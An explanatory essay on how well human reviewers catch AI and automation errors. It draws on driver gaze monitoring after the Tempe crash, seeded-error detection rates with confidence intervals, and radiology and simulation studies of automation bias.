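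A camera that tracks the driver's gaze comes closer to measuring attention. After the Tempe crash, Uber fitted cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor, who examines the video. The NTSB's braking figures imply that the Tempe driver had to brake fully about two seconds before impact to stop in time. If the chime sounded after three seconds, her last look down would have set it off three seconds before impact, leaving her about one second to look up, understand what was happening and brake.

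The earlier warnings would have been more useful. Seven of her looks away in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds, so the chime would have sounded repeatedly. A supervisor could also have received a report of the 26.5-second look more than 20 minutes before the crash. The camera's main advantage is that it can reveal a habit of looking away before it causes harm, if somebody reads the reports.

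Gaze is an imperfect measure of attention, because a driver looking at the road, like a reviewer looking at the text, may be thinking about something else. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect more visual signals when the display keeps them from looking away, which suggests that they miss some signals because they look away. But people also miss more signals over time in listening tasks, where it doesn't matter where they look.

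### Planting errors to see who finds them

To find out what a watcher would notice, a tester can supply something to notice. Airport security does this with *threat image projection*. Software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the system records a hit and explains that the threat was false. If the screener clears it, the system records a miss. A review tool can do the same with *seeded errors*, known mistakes placed among the AI's outputs. The *detection rate* is the share that the reviewer catches:

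detection rate = seeded errors caught / seeded errors shown

Uber used a version of this in training, when drivers on a closed course had to respond to motorised pedestrian dummies. The Tempe driver had completed her training. Announced tests show what people can do when they are trying. Unannounced tests during normal work come closer to measuring how they behave on an ordinary evening, which is what the risk on the road depends on.

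Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, a detection rate of 70%. The reviewer may have been lucky or unlucky with those 20, so the figure needs a margin of uncertainty. One standard choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of seeded errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 errors, the interval is 48% to 85%, so the reviewer may miss anywhere from about one in seven to about half of all such errors.

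| Errors caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48–85% |
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 64–95% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| 140 of 200 | 70% | 63–76% |

A manager who ranked the reviewer with 17 above the reviewer with 14 would be relying mostly on chance. Even a reviewer who catches all 20 errors could still miss about one in six over the long run. Two hundred errors give a usable estimate, but if a reviewer handles 200 items a day and one in a hundred contains a seeded error, it takes ten working days to reach 20 errors and a hundred to reach 200. Ten reviewers together would reach 200 in ten days, so an organisation can measure its team's performance long before it can fairly compare individuals.

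The interval accounts only for chance, not for seeded errors that differ from real ones or for a reviewer who catches every error by rejecting everything. An airport screener who flagged every bag would have a detection rate of 100%, so testers also need to count how many correct items the reviewer rejects.

### Making the test resemble the work

The choice of errors to plant in a test can determine its result. In the experiment with coding agents, a test with only billing defects would have suggested a detection rate of 75%, while a test with only defects in merging class times would have suggested 8%. In airport screening, a projected threat is a poor test if it has a telltale outline or if screeners have seen the same image many times. Obvious spelling mistakes would also be a poor test of doctors who check AI-written notes, because omissions are common in those notes.

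*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a way to measure this problem. It compares how often a checker misses the AI's own errors with how often the same checker misses errors from another source:

ρ = miss rate on the AI's own errors / miss rate on independently seeded errors

If a reviewer misses 30% of the seeded errors but 60% of the AI's own, ρ is 2. The test would give a detection rate of 70%, although the reviewer catches only 40% of the AI's own errors. Fluent AI errors could plausibly have this effect because they look like correct text, whereas a tester's mistakes may stand out. To calculate ρ, an organisation needs real AI errors that someone other than the reviewer has found, and it can also use these as seeded errors.

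Frequency is harder to get right, because a test that makes errors more common also makes them easier to find. The mammogram readers caught 88% of the cancers in the set where cancer was common, but only 70% of the same cancers in the clinic. A hospital that relied on the first figure would have underestimated the misses by more than half. Testers can reduce the bias by scattering a few seeded errors through a lot of ordinary work, but then they need longer to collect enough of them.

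If the organisation never stops seeding errors, their higher frequency may become a benefit. Suppose one AI output in 1,000 contains a real error and the organisation seeds another ten. Reviewers now encounter errors 11 times as often, and they have more reason to keep looking if they can't tell seeded errors from real ones. Several of the studies in *Vigilance and Target Detection* found that people who trained with frequent signals did better later, even when signals became rare. But the detection rate measured during seeding applies to reviewers who know they are being tested, and it may not hold if the seeding stops.

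Reviewers may also change their behaviour in ways that make the test less useful. They may learn to recognise seeded errors and look only for those, warn colleagues about them, or assume that a real error is another test and not report it to anyone who could fix the cause. Telling reviewers immediately after each decision whether an error was seeded would prevent this last problem. It might also help maintain attention, though the student experiments had mixed results. The software must stop every seeded error after the reviewer's decision, so that no patient receives a reply containing one.

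### Proposals for people who review AI

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends testing the people who check AI-written and AI-tested software in this way. It proposes measuring reviewers' detection rate in periodic tests without AI help, to check that they still have the skill, and tracking their detection rate for faults seeded in their normal work, to check that they are still using it. The seeding is also meant to keep reviewers in practice. The paper presents its main claims as hypotheses for others to test.

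Tracking the rate over time matters because an average can hide the decline that Mackworth found. A team that catches 90 of 100 seeded errors in the first half hour of a shift and 50 of 100 in the last averages 70% across the two periods. Shorter shifts might help that team, but they would do little for one that catches 70 of 100 in both periods.

The paper also suggests comparing how often reviewers override the AI with how often the AI is known to be wrong. This needs no seeded errors, only an independent estimate of the AI's error rate, and it gives an upper limit on the detection rate:

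detection rate ≤ override rate / AI error rate

If an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs and the reviewer overrides five outputs, the reviewer caught at most 10% of the errors, however long the reviews took. Even 50 overrides, which would match the AI's error rate, would not show that the reviewer had caught any errors, because all 50 overridden outputs could have been correct.

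## Radiologists given wrong AI suggestions

Radiology experiments offer more evidence about why reviewers miss errors than seeded-error tests, which measure only how many they miss. Researchers can choose images whose correct reading they already know, pair them with wrong AI suggestions, and record where the radiologist looks.

### Twelve wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories in which 1 and 2 mean benign and 4 and 5 point towards cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the product credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

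The table gives the average share of mammograms that the radiologists put in the correct category.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the AI's suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the average very experienced radiologist rated between five and six of the 12 images correctly, compared with between two and three for the average inexperienced one. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger.

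The experiment is more than three years old, but progress in AI since then hardly dates it, because it didn't use a real AI. Every image came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have rated the 12 images unaided. Those images may have been harder than the rest, though that is unlikely to explain all of a gap of 37 to 60 percentage points. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since categories 1 and 2 are both benign. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the percentages directly to practice, because the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a real tool.

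Dratsch and colleagues measured the radiologists' accuracy, bias and confidence, and how accurate they thought the AI was, but not their reading time. In a time log, a radiologist who studied the image for a minute and then deferred to the AI would have looked the same as one who took a minute and got it right.

Answers alone can't show why someone followed bad advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with trainee radiologists, counts a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This definition covers trainees who paid no attention, those who thought hard and then deferred to the AI, and those who would have made the same mistake without it.

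### How people come to follow bad advice

In their review of earlier experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency and most automation bias as problems of attention. They report that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as they usually do for a reviewer with a full inbox.

Manzey's later experiments led his group to distinguish three ways that people follow wrong advice. Suppose an AI rates a mammogram as benign although it shows a small tumour. One radiologist might never look at that part of the image. A second might look straight at the tumour without taking it in. A third might see it clearly but decide that the AI is probably right. The table shows which of these a timer or an eye tracker could reveal.

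| What goes wrong | Elapsed time | Attended time | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not looking for contrary evidence | Only if the review was too short for a full check | The same, but with some absences removed | Yes, if the eyes never reach the evidence |
| Looking without taking it in | No | No | At most a hint, such as an unusually brief look |
| Seeing it but giving it too little weight | No | No | No, because it looks like a careful review |

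Of the three measures, only gaze can show that a reviewer skipped a check in a review of normal length. Software can sometimes get similar information more cheaply by recording which pieces of evidence the reviewer opens, as Manzey's group did.

### Opening all the evidence and still getting it wrong

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an alarm went off and, for most of the students, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis. To check it, students had to click to reveal tank levels, flow rates or graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. Two to four of these readings were enough to check most diagnoses. The students also had two side tasks, so they never gave the system their full attention.

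The aid was right for a long time and then proposed a wrong diagnosis. Up to half of the students who worked with it followed the bad advice. Of those 18, only seven had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid.

Total time would have been a poor way to find those 11, but time per reading was informative. Students who caught the error spent much longer on a reading when it conflicted with the diagnosis than when the aid was right. Students who opened conflicting readings but missed the error spent no longer than usual. As with the programmers who judged AI-written assertions, the extra time may have come after the students noticed that something was wrong.

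In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them couldn't correctly report what they had looked at. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but couldn't give a clear reason for accepting it. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, four had trouble recalling the readings.

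Across both experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed wrong advice had opened all the evidence against it. An auditor who relied on a log of opened documents would have passed all 16. The recall test is also imperfect, because a person can take in a number and forget it a moment later. Professionals may behave differently from students in a laboratory.

### The same reading time, spent differently

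Radiologists can view a whole mammogram without clicking, so researchers track their eyes instead. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 experienced breast-screening radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI support. Half of the mammograms showed cancer. The AI gave suspicious regions a score from 1 to 100. A camera in front of the screen tracked where the radiologists looked, using infrared light reflected from their eyes, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

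| Average | Without AI | With AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | No |
| Time looking at the lesion region | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | Yes |
| Time until the first look at the lesion region | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | No |
| Share of the breast covered | 11.1% | 9.5% | Yes |
| Accuracy (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.97 | Yes |

Accuracy here is the probability that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Radiologists also found 87.2% of the cancers when they used AI, up from 81.7% without it, and cleared slightly more of the healthy cases, but either change could be due to chance.

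With AI, the radiologists looked at the lesion for about a second longer and covered about a seventh less of the breast, while the total time barely changed. Suppose a radiologist spends 30 seconds on an image, five of them on one suspicious region. If an AI marks that region, the radiologist might spend ten seconds there and 20 on the rest. A log of total time would show 30 seconds in both cases. The change helps if the cancer is in the marked region and hurts if it is somewhere else.

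Even without AI, these radiologists' gaze covered only about a ninth of the breast, counting the area close to each point where their eyes rested. Experts evidently don't need to look directly at everything, so an organisation could not replace its timer with a rule that reviewers must look at most of the image. A doctor checking a summary might likewise have good reason to read some parts of a record closely and others hardly at all.

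Gommers and colleagues call the new pattern more efficient, and it was for their images. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, they also acknowledged that steering a radiologist's eyes towards suspicious areas raises concerns about automation bias. Whether this steering does harm depends on what happens when the AI marks the wrong place or nothing at all.

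### When the AI misses the cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this with real mistakes by a commercial AI tool. Ten readers from the English breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 cases in which the tool had missed the cancer and 14 in which it had raised a false alarm.

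In the 14 cases where the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers always worked without AI first, but that order is unlikely to explain the fall, because seeing the images a second time should have made the cancers easier to find.

The radiologists' eyes came to rest slightly less often on these cases, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, or 11 times instead of just under 12 over a 25-second reading. This difference was statistically significant across the group. Each look was also about 0.02 seconds shorter in some cases. The paper's abstract says this happened in the false-alarm cases, whereas AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* says it happened when the AI missed the cancer. Both differences are too small for a supervisor to pick out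 a bad reading, even though the radiologists missed about twice as many of these cancers.

AuntMinnie also reports that the median reading took 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing and 34 seconds when it marked four or more places. Readers need time to examine each mark. But a cancer that the AI missed may well be in an image with no marks, so the software may encourage readers to spend the least time on the images where they most need to search for themselves.

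The readers didn't always follow the AI's suggestions. In the 14 healthy cases where it raised a false alarm, they correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. The AI placed three marks on one normal mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly rated that mammogram as suspicious on their own, but only two did so with AI, and the low scores may have reassured them.

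False alarms did more harm in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI wrongly marked something, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 ratings, down from 19 of 30. For very experienced readers, the number stayed at 19 of 30. With so few readers, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but experience seems to help people reject a mark that they can inspect. It is harder for them to question the AI when it fails to mark something.

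### Reasonable trust in a tool that happens to be wrong

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that many errors with computer aids come from decisions under uncertainty, even though complacency often seems the natural explanation. Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance that a faint spot is cancer, and knows that the AI marks 90% of cancers and 20% of harmless spots. If the AI doesn't mark the spot, the odds change from 1 to 1 to

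0.1 / 0.8 = 1 to 8

or a probability of about 11%. The radiologist has good reason to worry much less, even though in this particular case the spot may be cancer. A researcher who looked only at cases where the AI was wrong would see an expert give up a correct suspicion.

In the study by Taib and colleagues, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers because the researchers chose cases to include its mistakes. A missing mark was therefore much weaker evidence of no cancer than in the example. Readers who expected the tool to perform as usual would have trusted it too much on these cases, but they were not necessarily careless. The size of the fall does not show how much harm to expect in a clinic.

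Test sets like these also contain far more cancer than screening does. Jeremy Wolfe, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), puts the rate in North American screening at about 0.4%. In these studies, half of the images in one and two-thirds in the other showed cancer. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, so unaided radiologists would probably also miss a larger share of cancers in practice than they did in these studies.

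### What might help

According to RSNA, Dratsch has suggested that developers could display the probability of each AI output, hospitals could teach staff how the system reaches its outputs, and users could be made to feel accountable for their own decisions. Displaying probabilities seems most promising against false alarms, judging by the mammogram with three low scores. It does little for a cancer the AI has missed, because the tool Taib and colleagues used showed nothing for regions with scores below 10.

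Manzey's second experiment tested a different remedy, letting people experience a failure. Half of the students got a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. When the aid was wrong at the end, two of those 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't seen it fail. A warning alone had not been enough for those nine students. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey write in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report on the same experiment, that every student was told the aid was imperfect and that they should always check it.

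In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings before accepting a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. They kept checking even as their trust in the aid recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses. Yet the time from alarm to decision did not differ significantly between the groups, so a manager who measured only time would have had no evidence that the remedy worked. The result depends on just 11 wrong decisions. The longest sessions lasted about two hours, so they don't show how often people would need a reminder. Seeded errors that software reveals after each decision could provide regular reminders.

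Another option is to withhold the AI's suggestion until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. This prevents the AI from narrowing the first search, but the reviewer can still follow the AI afterwards. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes a study in Milan in which radiologists who had already made a decision were given deliberately wrong AI advice. They followed it in about a third of cases. The AI can therefore still influence reviewers who decide first, though this figure doesn't show whether deciding first reduced that influence.

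Recording the first judgement also lets an auditor see when a reviewer abandoned a correct answer. A hospital could require a second opinion whenever a radiologist withdraws a suspicion after seeing the AI's reading. In the Taib study, this might have caught many of the cancers that the readers found only without AI. But the same readers wrongly suspected cancer in about four-fifths of the healthy cases in which the AI later raised a false alarm, so the rule would have created extra work.

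Making reviewers wait before they can accept a suggestion looks less promising. The 16 students who opened all the evidence and still followed the wrong diagnosis had already done what the delay is meant to encourage. The other 13 might have used the time to finish checking, or might just have waited. An organisation that does impose a delay would probably do better to put it before the suggestion appears, when the reviewer has only the image to look at, than afterwards, when the answer already seems settled.

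### Faster review can be just as good

A shorter review is not necessarily worse. In the first life-support experiment, students with an automated aid identified faults faster, managed them better and reported less workload than students without one. They also learned which readings mattered. As the session went on, they opened fewer of the useful but non-essential readings, while still opening more than 90% of the essential ones.

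Some of the speed came from skipped checks. All the aids gave the same diagnostic help, but the students whose aid was the most automated, and also carried out the repair, accepted its diagnoses sooner than the other students did. They were also the most likely to skip part of a check when the fault was complex and the check was laborious. A shorter time can therefore reflect both better-directed work and skipped checks.

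Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists were more accurate with AI and took about the same time. If AI makes radiologists more accurate in 30 seconds of reading, it could plausibly let them match their unaided accuracy in less time, but the experiment didn't test this. A hospital that tried it would need to report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, because average accuracy can be high even if radiologists check the AI's suggestions poorly.

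Suppose an AI reads 95 of 100 images correctly. A radiologist working alone reads 80 correctly, including four of the five that the AI gets wrong. With the AI, the same radiologist takes half the time and reads 91 correctly, but only one of those five. Patients as a group are better off because the faster reading is more accurate, although it is a much worse check on the AI.
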